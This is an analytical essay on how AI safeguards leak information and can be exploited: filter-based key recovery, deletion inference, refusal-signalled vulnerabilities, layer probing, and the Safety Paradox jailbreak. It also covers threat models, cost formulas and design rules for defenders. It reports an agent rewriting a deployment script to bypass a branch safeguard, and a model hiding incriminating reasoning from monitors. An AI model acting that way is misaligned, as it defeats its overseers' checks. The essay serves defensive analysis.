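Some defences against poisoning also reveal information to attackers. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending it updates computed from their own data. A defence called FoolsGold reduces the influence of devices whose updates are too similar, since they may belong to one attacker. An attacker can therefore send updates resembling a particular person's and check whether they affect the model. If they don't, that person is probably taking part. In a small test with five ordinary participants, this worked 85% of the time, against 67.5% for an attack that didn't exploit the defence.

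Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates from training data, because leaving them in creates much greater privacy risks. Their attack works only for someone who can add to the training data and has a specific target in mind, whereas a model that has memorised repeated text may disclose it to anyone.

### Filters that block memorised text

Some systems check each reply against the training data and block exact matches. If such a system outputs a passage, the passage was not in the data. Failure to output a passage is weaker evidence that it was in the data, because the model may have given it a low probability. An attacker can reduce this doubt with a prompt that makes the passage the obvious continuation. If the passage still doesn't appear, the filter probably blocked it, which suggests it was in the data.

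Debenedetti and colleagues used this to recover private cryptographic keys, long strings of random characters that prove a computer user's identity. They built a filter from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of small open-weight language models, and added 1,000 keys to it. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, one piece at a time, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries. The models had never trained on the keys, so all the leaked information came from the filter.

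At one query per second, 340,000 queries would take about four days, and a provider that limits or monitors usage could notice them. The attacker must also know how the secret text begins, which is easy for keys because they share a standard header. A developer can prevent this leak by removing keys and passwords from the data before building the model or the filter.

The team also tested GitHub's commercial coding assistant, Copilot, without knowing how its filter worked. They checked whether Copilot would reproduce successive changes to a popular open-source project. With the filter on, it could reproduce every sampled change made after October 2021, which suggests that its training data ended around then. The test shows that a deployed filter can leak information about training data, although this particular date is harmless.

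Other filters expose users instead of training data. To detect attackers who try many slight variations of an image, a service can record every image it receives and reject new ones that are too similar. If the record covers all users, anyone can upload an image and learn from a rejection that someone else has already submitted it. In a test with 1,000 images that users had submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't, this attack made no mistakes. Keeping a separate record for each user would stop the leak, but attackers could then avoid detection by spreading their attempts over several accounts. A provider gives away much less if it searches its logs later and shows no immediate response.

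### Comparing a model before and after deletion

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask a company to delete their data. For a trained model, this can mean deleting the stored record and also removing its influence on the model, which is called machine unlearning. The surest method is to retrain the model without the record, but anyone who has used the model both before and after retraining can compare the two versions.

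*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) illustrates the problem with a published salary total. If the total falls from 500,000 to 450,000 when Alice deletes her data, anyone who saw both figures can work out that she earned 50,000. Perfect deletion doesn't prevent this, because the difference between the totals exposes her. The paper adds that a deletion can also expose people who never asked for one. If the total covered only Alice and Bob, the new figure would be Bob's salary.

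Chen and colleagues tested this on models that classify records and output confidence scores. The attacker has a copy of someone's record and queries the model about it before and after the deletion. The attacker also trains separate models, deletes records from them, and uses the results to train an attack model to recognize deletions.

The measure of success was the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a deleted record than to one that was never in the data. Guessing gives 0.5. On a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, an ordinary attack on the original model reached close to 0.5, while comparing the models from before and after the deletion reached 0.89. This was one of the stronger results. The decision tree had memorised little, so deletion created nearly all of the risk. The attack also worked when the developer deleted several records together.

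The attacker must have queried the model about the right record before its deletion. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that access to both versions of the model is sometimes impractical. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker can query a public service at any time and save the results. That is plausible if the attacker is already targeting a particular person, but less so if the attacker takes an interest only after the deletion.

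Reporting only the predicted category, without a confidence score, prevented the attack, as did differential privacy and temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence scores to reveal less. Reporting only the highest score did not prevent it. Chatbots usually return text without scores, which should make this version of the attack harder. However, *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) presents successful attacks on language models too, and some of its attacks reconstruct the deleted data instead of only detecting that it was deleted.

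### Refusals that point to vulnerable code

A refusal can also reveal something about the material a user submits. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described what it calls guardrail-based vulnerability discovery. Its *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* argues that guardrails meant to keep models from helping attackers can signal problems that defenders can interpret and act on.

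Refusals can help an attacker locate flawed code if a model or classifier refuses partly because it recognises a weakness in the code. Suppose a company submits 1,000 pieces of code with identical instructions, and 20 contain a serious flaw. If the model refuses 60% of the flawed pieces and 3% of the others, it refuses 12 flawed pieces and about 29 sound ones. About 29% of the refused pieces are therefore flawed, compared with 2% of all the pieces submitted.

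A refusal quickly becomes weaker evidence of a flaw as false positives increase. If the model refused 20% of the sound code, only about 6% of refusals would involve flawed code. A wide safety margin, like the one Anthropic keeps on its cyber classifiers, therefore makes refusals less informative to an attacker as well as blocking requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that attack-related wording can also trigger refusals, so a refusal is evidence about the code only if the model accepts the same instructions with other code.

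Defenders probably gain more from this than attackers. A company can submit all of its private source code and fix what it finds, whereas an outsider can submit only code that is public or stolen. For open-source software, both sides can get the same list, and an attacker benefits by acting before the maintainers release a fix. But the list doesn't include an explanation of what the flaw is or how to exploit it. A defender with vetted access to a less restricted model could ask for one, and so could an attacker with a capable model that had been modified not to refuse.

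A refusal that signals a flaw reveals no more to an attacker than an unguarded model would, because that model would have described the flaw outright. The refusal still withholds less than its developer may have intended.

### Which layer blocked the request

An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request can work on the layers one at a time, as McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, demonstrated. They suggest several ways to make this harder:

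- Make all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request.
- Run every request through all the stages even after one has flagged it, so that the response time reveals nothing.
- Restrict access to the safeguard models and their close relatives, including through open-weight releases and separate moderation services.
- Build safeguard models that differ from public ones, for example by training them on private data.

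The first two hide which layer stopped a request, while the others make it harder to develop an attack on a substitute. Running all the stages should add little computation on ordinary traffic, since a good classifier blocks well under 1% of it. Uniform refusals have a less obvious drawback: they can keep users from noticing a safeguard's mistakes, as with Fable 5's invisible safeguard. To avoid this, a provider could say that a safeguard stopped the request without saying which one. That isn't possible on a system like Fable 5, where a classifier's block visibly switches the user to a weaker model but the model's own refusal does not.

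When McKenzie and colleagues wrote their paper, Claude Opus 4's responses revealed which safeguard layer had blocked a request, and GPT-5 users could infer this by comparing successive queries.

### The Safety Paradox

The leaks described so far come from decisions that an attacker can see. Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Paradox*, make a stronger claim, that the ability to recognise harm itself makes a model easier to misuse. They tested a jailbreak that tries to turn a model's judgement of what is unsafe into a guide for producing it. Their argument rests on this formula:

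logit(*B*) = logit(*p*) + log *J*

- *p* is the probability that the model gives a harmful reply when someone asks directly.
- *J* is the model's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate when it judges whether replies are unsafe. If *J* is 10, the model is ten times as likely to flag a harmful reply as a harmless one.
- *B* is the probability that a reply is harmful, given that the model judges it unsafe. The paper treats this as the jailbreak's success rate.
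- logit(*x*) means log(*x* / (1 − *x*)), the logarithm of the odds.

Written without logarithms, the formula multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by *J*. If *p* is 1% and *J* is 10, *B* is about 9%. For any fixed *p* above zero, *B* approaches 100% as the model's judgement improves.

The formula is correct because it is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. It is also a rearrangement of the earlier formula for the share of a classifier's blocks that are correct. For a classifier, a high value is good because it means few of the blocks are false alarms. The value measures danger only if a jailbreak can make the model write replies as though someone had selected them from the ones it would flag. Bayes' theorem can't establish that assumption about how models behave.

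Even if the assumption holds, safer models need not be more vulnerable. Safety training lowers *p* as well as raising *J*, and these changes have opposite effects on *B*. For example, cutting *p* from 1% to 0.1% while raising *J* from 10 to 100 leaves *B* at about 9%. The paradox arises only if *J* rises by a larger factor than the odds of a harmful reply fall.

### Checking the formula against the results

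Hoang and colleagues measured how accurately 30 open-weight models classified 596 queries as harmful or harmless, and how often the jailbreak succeeded against those models on 520 harmful requests. Models that classified queries more accurately were usually easier to jailbreak, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was 0.83 on a second set of harmful requests.

General ability could produce such a correlation without any paradox. The models that resisted the jailbreak were mostly old or small, such as the Llama 2 family and a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Such models may be bad at both judging harm and following a complicated request. If general ability correlated at 0.9 with each measure and nothing else connected the two measures, they would still correlate at 0.81.

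The formula predicts actual success rates, which makes for a stricter test. The paper's table of training experiments gives *p* and accuracy for four models, but not the separate error rates needed for *J*. If a model makes both kinds of error equally often, *J* is its accuracy divided by its error rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 79.4% accuracy, that is 79.4 / 20.6, or about 3.9. The same calculation for all four models gives:

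| Model | Harmful replies to direct requests (*p*) | Accuracy | *J* with equal errors | Predicted *B* | Observed success | *J* needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.3% | 66.6% | 2.0 | 4% | 52.3% | about 47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.2% | 66.5% | 2.0 | 2% | 82.8% | about 400 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.0% | 74.3% | 2.9 | 0% | 19.6% | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9% | 79.4% | 3.9 | 10% | 81.1% | about 140 |

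The predictions are far too low for every model. Uneven error rates could account for some of the gap, because *J* becomes very large when false positives are rare. If half of the test queries were harmful, Llama-3.1-8B could reach 79.4% accuracy by catching 59% of harmful queries and wrongly flagging only 0.4% of harmless ones, giving the required *J* of about 140. Qwen2.5-3B would have to catch only a third of harmful queries and wrongly flag fewer than one harmless query in 1,000, which seems less likely. It also has the lowest accuracy of the four models but needs the highest *J*, the opposite of what the argument implies.

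No value of *J* fits Falcon3-7B if *p* is really zero, but a test of 520 requests can't rule out a *p* as high as about 0.6%. Even at that rate, *J* would have to be about 40.

The formula requires the model's error rates on its own possible replies to one particular request, but the paper measured accuracy on a general set of queries. A separate classifier labeled which replies were harmful, and its standard of harm may differ from the model's. Its labels matched the human majority on about 92% of a test set, so its errors might explain some of Falcon3-7B's result but not the gap between 10% and 81%.

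The simplest explanation is that the jailbreak also makes models more willing to comply, as other jailbreaks do. With a *J* of 3.9, it would have to raise *p* itself from 2.9% to about 53% to reach the observed rate on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of its success would then have little to do with how well the model recognises harm. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reactions to the wording can outweigh the effect they describe.

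### Training models to judge better or worse

A correlation can't show whether better judgement causes the vulnerability, so the team also changed the models' judgement. They trained each of the four models on 4,096 examples with GRPO, the method described earlier. They rewarded one version of each model for judging examples correctly and gave another version random rewards, which were meant to make its judgement worse.

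| Model | Accuracy: worse / original / better | Jailbreak success: worse / original / better |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.4% / 66.6% / 67.1% | 48.9% / 52.3% / 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.3% / 66.5% / 67.0% | 81.5% / 82.8% / 84.6% |
| Falcon3-7B | 70.6% / 74.3% / 81.5% | 18.1% / 19.6% / 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% / 79.4% / 81.9% | 24.4% / 81.1% / 90.3% |

This is the paper's best evidence. Several of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but all four models follow the predicted order. If the training had no effect, each model would have a one-in-six chance of following that order, and all four would follow it in about one in 1,300 experiments.

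The formula also predicts changes better than absolute rates. Again assuming equal errors, it predicts that the improvement in accuracy would raise the jailbreak's success rate on Falcon3-7B from the observed 19.6% to about 27%, not far below the actual 31.2%. It is less accurate for the degraded Llama-3.1-8B, where it predicts about 53% and the jailbreak succeeded 24.4% of the time.

That large drop may have other causes. Hoang and colleagues describe replies to direct requests as unaffected by the training, but the share that were harmful fell from 2.9% to 1.2% in the degraded Llama-3.1-8B, or from about 15 replies to six. The model may have become slightly more cautious in general. Training on random rewards could also have made it worse at the kind of task the jailbreak depends on, without changing what it knows about harm. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely moved, but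 neither test measures that ability. Training a model on an unrelated classification task with random rewards would help separate these explanations.

The results support the more modest claim that teaching a model to judge harm can make this particular jailbreak work better. In Llama-3.1-8B, this training raised the jailbreak's success rate by nine percentage points. That increase is added exposure from the extra training, but a model without any safety training would have answered the direct request without a jailbreak.

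### Why GPT-5 resisted more often

The jailbreak succeeded on 99.0% of requests to GPT-5 Chat, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, and on 33.7% of requests to GPT-5 set to low reasoning. Hoang and colleagues attribute the difference to deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains a model to recall its safety rules and apply them before it answers. The model then uses its judgement to check the request as well as to follow it.

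GPT-5 and GPT-5 Chat may differ in other ways, so a comparison within one model is more convincing. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, success fell from 98.7% without reasoning to 91.2% at the low reasoning setting, 6.9% at medium and 0.2% at high.

Longer reasoning does not always raise success. On GPT-5, success rose to around 51.5% at the medium and high reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 93.7% and 96.2% at every setting, though it used only about 120 tokens of reasoning. Turning reasoning on reduced success from 98.8% to 76.3% on Gemma 4 26B but raised it from 43.5% to 95.2% on Qwen 3.6 35B. The amount of reasoning seems to matter less than how a model has learned to use it.

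With reasoning, the jailbreak almost stopped working on GPT-OSS-20B, though reasoning probably didn't make the model much worse at recognising harm. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the paradox, and it means developers don't have to keep a model ignorant of harm to protect it. A separate output classifier is another safe way to use good judgement, because it reads the finished reply and the user can't ask it to write one.

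## The threat model of a deployed system

A threat model describes what a system protects, from whom, and what those attackers can do. For a language-model service, the things to protect usually include users' data, the model's weights and the people whom a misused model could harm. Safeguards also need protection, because anyone who can manipulate their decisions can stop other people's work or change what the model learns.

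The table treats each safeguard as a component with privileges. A "web author" is anyone whose page, file or review the system might read.

| Safeguard | Who can influence it | What it may decide | What its failure costs | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users and web authors through the prompt; fine-tuning customers, data suppliers and insiders through training; holders of the weights directly | Whether the model answers | A harmful answer, or a refusal of useful work | Users notice refusals; a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses it |
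| Input and output classifiers | Users and web authors; users again as data suppliers, through rapid response; insiders | Whether to block a request, cut off a reply or switch models | Misuse, or lost work for everyone who asks about a blocked subject | Users, if the block is visible; the provider, if it breaks refusals down by subject |
| Activation probe | Users and web authors; fine-tuning customers, by changing the activations it reads; insiders | Whether a stronger check examines the exchange | Harmful exchanges skip the later checks | The provider, if it samples exchanges that the probe let through |
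| Judge model in training | Data suppliers; fine-tuning customers who write scoring instructions; insiders | Which answers the model learns to give | Changed behaviour in every later conversation | Testers, after training |
| Training-data filter | Data suppliers, fine-tuning customers, insiders | Which examples the model learns from | Poisoned data gets in, or the filter leaks private data | Probably nobody without an audit |
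| Guardrail or monitor for an agent | Web authors, users, insiders, the agent itself | Whether an action goes ahead and the session continues | A harmful action, or a task abandoned halfway | The user sees a pause but may never see a missed action |
| Logs and account enforcement | Users, account thieves, insiders | Whether an account keeps its access | Misuse goes unseen, or an innocent customer loses access | The customer who loses access |

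When a safety mechanism wrongly blocks a request, there is usually a victim who can complain, unlike with many missed attacks and backdoors. But a user who gets a refusal can't tell whether it was an ordinary false positive or was caused by a planted document, and the provider, who could tell, may never hear about the refusal.

### Three deployments

In a closed chat service, the main danger comes from components that all users have in common, such as a classifier that the provider retrains on their jailbreaks. A business that builds on the service also serves all its customers through one account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that such a business can attach an identifier to each person's traffic. OpenAI can then act against that person without restricting the business. If the business omits the identifier, one hostile customer could in principle get its service restricted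 for every customer.

OpenAI also gives accounts it assesses as higher-risk a stricter version of Astra, which refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests that the standard version allows. A false flag on an account could therefore affect many conversations, compared with perhaps one for a false flag on a message. When a block triggers in a system that switches models, the user loses the difference in capability between the two models. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 scores about as well as the older Opus 4.8 in areas where its classifiers trigger.

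An agent that reads outside documents is exposed to strangers who have no account, and its safeguards often have more authority. The monitor that OpenAI built for Astra reads the agent's reasoning, actions, inputs and outputs as it works, and can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can review what happened and resume. Other conversations, including those stopped through the API, can't resume, so a false alarm ends the job. Stopping halfway can also do damage, for example if the agent has cancelled an old booking but not yet made the new one. A correct alarm may come too late because the monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance.

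An agent's resistance to prompt injection doesn't by itself protect against false alarms. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 planted attacks on Astra with its safeguards on. Given 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% succeeded, against 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks tried to make the agent do something harmful, such as stealing data. To cause a false alarm, an attacker doesn't have to persuade the agent of anything, because the planted text only has to look bad to the monitor.

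The agent itself may also interfere with a safeguard, even without an attacker. In a simulation based on coding work at OpenAI, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. OpenAI's monitor flagged behaviour this serious in 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks.

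After an open-weight release, the developer can't see requests, update the copies or recall a poisoned version. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals, and defences against weight edits would probably delay them only briefly. Honest operators who keep the refusals will still find that the model rejects some harmless requests. If operators add a public guard model, attackers can practise on an identical copy. Operators can prevent this by retraining the guard on private data, but that requires labelled examples and some expertise.

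### When a safeguard pays

A safeguard is worth having when:

harm prevented > added exposure + cost of ordinary errors

Over one day, this becomes:

*n* × *c* × *L* > *E* + *b* × *f* × *w*

Here *n* is the number of harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer, *c* is the share of them that the safeguard stops, and *L* is the average harm from one such answer. On the right side, *b* is the number of harmless requests, *f* is the false positive rate, *w* is the loss from a wrong block, and *E* is the average daily loss from attacks that only the safeguard makes possible. Computing costs also belong on the right, but the example leaves them out.

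The table applies the rule to two classifiers, using invented figures. One protects a public chat service with a very capable model. The other protects the support chatbot in the earlier planted-document example. Both suffer two attacks a year, and each attack goes unnoticed for 30 days.

| Per day | Public chat service | Support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful answers prevented | 18, at $5,000 each | 5, at $60 each |
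| Harm prevented | $90,000 | $300 |
| Ordinary wrong blocks, at $2 each | 500, or $1,000 | 100, or $200 |
| Extra wrong blocks during an attack | 4,900 | 995 |
| Added exposure, averaged over the year | $1,611 | $327 |
| Net result | $87,389 gained | $227 lost |

In the attack on the chat service, a poisoned update blocks 98% of questions on a subject that makes up 0.5% of traffic. Even under this attack, the classifier would be worth using if the average harmful answer did more than about $145 of damage.

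The chatbot's classifier gains $100 a day on ordinary traffic, but the added exposure to attacks outweighs that gain. The operator could remove the classifier or make up for its mediocre performance by detecting attacks faster. If monitoring caught each planted document after three days instead of 30, the added exposure would fall to $33 a day and the classifier would be worth keeping.

The weak point of the rule is *L*, because nobody knows the average harm from an answer about a dangerous pathogen to within a factor of ten, and a provider can justify any classifier by assuming a large enough figure. *E* is unstable, because attackers choose their targets and will attack more often if their attacks work.

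Comparing two settings of a safeguard makes the judgement more concrete. Ignoring changes in added exposure, the stricter setting pays when:

*L* / *w* > (extra false positive rate × (1 − *p*)) / (extra true positive rate × *p*)

where *p* is the harmful share of requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's safeguarded systems on biology requests. The Astra system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also turned away 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, the newer system stops 167 more harmful requests per million and wrongly refuses about 37,000 more harmless ones. Each extra catch has to be worth at least 221 wrong refusals. If one in 100 is harmful, the figure drops to 22.

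Many people would accept frustrating 221 students to stop one person who is seriously trying to make a pathogen, but far fewer would accept it to stop a curious teenager. The comparison is rough because the two systems use different models and SecureBio's test requests are not a sample of real traffic.

### Vassilev's argument about finite guardrails

The decision rule assumes that safeguards make errors. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that such errors are unavoidable. The paper adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. NIST announced the journal version in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all hostile prompts.

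The argument starts from a policy that declares some prompts unacceptable. It assumes that every decision an AI system makes is a computation, so that a guardrail can be treated as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof. It also assumes that prompts can be any length. The set of unacceptable prompts is then infinite, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text. The proof has five steps:

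1. Choose a large number *n*, and consider this statement about an unacceptable prompt *x*: every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true of some of them.
3. Now write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and outputs that prompt.
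4. This program is short. Storing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest has a fixed length. If *n* is 1,000,000 and the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, then a program shorter than *n* would have produced it, which contradicts the statement that the checker had just accepted. So the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt, even where it is true.

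The reasoning up to this point follows a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Vassilev then concludes that some prompts will evade any policy. This doesn't follow, because the statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail would stop it. The search in step 3 even draws its prompts from the set that the paper defines as blocked by the policy.

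A guardrail that refuses every prompt shows a gap in Vassilev's argument. It is finite and the theorem applies to it, yet no prompt can defeat it. Such a guardrail is useless, but to rule it out, a proof of Vassilev's conclusion would have to use the fact that real guardrails must let useful requests through, which Vassilev's proof doesn't do.

Vassilev also extends the theorem to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. Here the search program has to be shorter than *n*, but *n* can't be much larger than the longest prompt, or the statement would be false of every prompt. A limit of one million tokens allows about 32 million bits of text, at four characters per token. The search program has to contain the guardrail, and a guardrail with eight billion parameters takes up 128 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. Step 4 would fail unless someone could compress the guardrail about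 4,000-fold. Vassilev treats the size of the program's fixed part as a constant and doesn't estimate it.

The conclusion may well be true anyway, since attackers have got past every heavily tested safeguard described so far. A related argument for a weaker claim is easier to defend. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, start from Turing's result that no general method can decide whether a program will ever halt. A program is safe if no exploit for it exists, which no finite list of passed tests can guarantee but a single working exploit can disprove. This limit on testing does not imply that every system has a flaw.

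### What finding the input costs

Both arguments leave out how hard it is to find the prompt. A guardrail whose only weakness would take attackers a century to discover is good enough for most purposes. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof gives attackers no method for finding the prompt, and says that this gives defenders an opportunity.

OpenAI's tests give some idea of the effort needed to find jailbreaks. One measured portion of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. That comes to $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, though this is not an estimate of the price of one jailbreak. The searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, which OpenAI then mitigated. Its testers could often read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so an outsider would probably have needed more attempts. Some attackers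 could still afford such a search.

According to NIST, Vassilev's response combines red teams that constantly search for new hostile prompts, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparation to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an exploit require more resources than attackers have.

This advice is sensible whether or not the proof works, but it has two difficulties. First, attackers can share what they find, so a successful attack has to be beyond the means of the richest attacker willing to publish, not just the average one. Second, *Rapid Poison* exploited continuous updating. A developer who follows the advice lets outsiders influence the guardrails more often, and so has more reason to protect the data behind each update.

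### Design rules and their costs

GuardBreaker can succeed only if software treats a missing verdict as a finding that the content is safe. A refusal should therefore count as a missing verdict, and another check should decide. In higher-risk uses of Astra, an alarm from a classifier that reads activations pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the reply continues. An attacker who triggers only the classifier can therefore delay the reply briefly but not block it. The second check takes extra computing, and someone who could trigger thousands of pauses might slow the service for everyone.

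When there is no second check, a person has to judge whether an alarm is real. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running agents that pauses the session, which the user can then resume if the alarm was false. But the user wants the task finished and may not understand the warning. After enough false alarms, many users will probably approve without reading.

Developers should also keep untrusted text away from models that write training data. They can't do this completely in rapid response, because a model has to read a jailbreak to imitate it. One model could read the jailbreak and fill in a form with fixed options, such as "fictional story" or "translation", and a second could write variants from the form alone. A prompt injection could then do little more than make the first model select the wrong option. But the options might not cover new kinds of jailbreak, which rapid response is meant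 to handle. Capping the number of variants per jailbreak is simpler. Lowering the cap from 1,000 to 50 would cut a single submission's influence by 95%, but would probably also weaken the retrained classifier.

A record of who added or changed each training example makes poisoning easier to clean up. Suppose a reviewer finds one deliberately mislabelled example in a set of 33,000. Without records, checking the rest at one a minute would take 550 hours. If the log shows that the same employee edited 400 examples, checking those takes less than seven hours. The log also has to record the source of each observed jailbreak, which means linking training data to users' accounts for as long as the data is in use. Records don't help find the first bad example, and they are worthless if the insider can edit them.

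Tests for induced false positives are the least familiar of these measures. An ordinary test counts how many harmless requests a safeguard blocks, while this one lets testers add a document, an image or a few words to harmless tasks, as a real attacker could, to make the tasks fail. Testers should report what access they had, because attacks that work with access to a classifier's weights often fail without it. If 300 independent attempts with one method all fail, that method's true success rate is probably below 1%, but a different method might still succeed. Testers also have to repeat the tests after every update. If a developer fixes the failures by simply raising the threshold for blocking, more harmful requests get through.

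Layers help most when they fail on different inputs. If two classifiers each miss a share *m* of harmful requests, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then:

share missed by both = *m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If each layer's miss rate *m* is 10%, both layers miss 1% of harmful requests when their errors are unrelated, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always miss the same requests. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training costs more, and it may not help much if both layers start from the same base model or learn from similar examples.

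How the layers combine matters as much as how many there are. Suppose two independent classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless ones:

| Rule for blocking | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | To get past | To cause a wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either classifier can block | 1% | 1.0% | Fool both | Fool one |
| Both must agree | 19% | 0.0025% | Fool one | Fool both |

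A system in which any layer can block a request resists jailbreaks well, but each added layer gives attackers another way to trigger a refusal. Requiring layers to agree before blocking makes refusals harder to trigger but jailbreaks easier. Letting any layer block suits a public model that could help someone build a weapon, while requiring agreement suits a support chatbot whose main risk is that it stops working. Systems that use a better check only on requests flagged by a check that takes less compute also require agreement, so the first check has to miss very little.

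### What developers' safety documents cover

Developers now rely heavily on these components. Astra is the first released model that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. With the public safeguards, it completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration of a flaw). With Daybreak Blue, the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders, it completed 92%. What a customer can get from Astra on these tasks depends almost entirely on the safeguards and on whether OpenAI accepts the customer as a vetted defender. A vetted account is therefore valuable to a thief, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

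Anthropic likewise relies on safeguards alone to separate Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5.5 has its own biology classifier.

OpenAI also depends on safeguards during development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's alignment as the main defence against misbehaviour by the model itself, with monitoring as an additional layer. It also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, so monitoring has become less dependable.

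The system card for Astra covers attacks on the safeguards themselves unevenly:

| Kind of attack | What OpenAI describes | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Tests with known and new jailbreaks, including work by four outside companies, which found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria | How the safeguards will hold up against attackers with more time |
| Removal | Encryption of stored models, access controls and measures against theft of the weights | How long stolen weights would keep refusing |
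| Corruption | A general programme against insider threats | Whether anyone has tried to poison the classifiers' training data in a test |
| Deliberate triggering | Refusals of ordinary harmless requests, which rose from 1.1% to 2.2% in biology for the model alone | How often an attacker could cause a refusal in someone else's session |
| Learning from decisions | Outside testers saw which stage had blocked a request, which helped them probe for weaknesses | How much ordinary customers can infer |

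OpenAI says the safeguards chapter is a public summary of an internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. The company may therefore have tested for poisoning and for induced false positives without saying so. It has good reason to withhold its methods, but less reason to withhold how often testers made the safeguards block harmless work. That figure would help customers decide whether to let an agent run unattended and would reveal very little to attackers.
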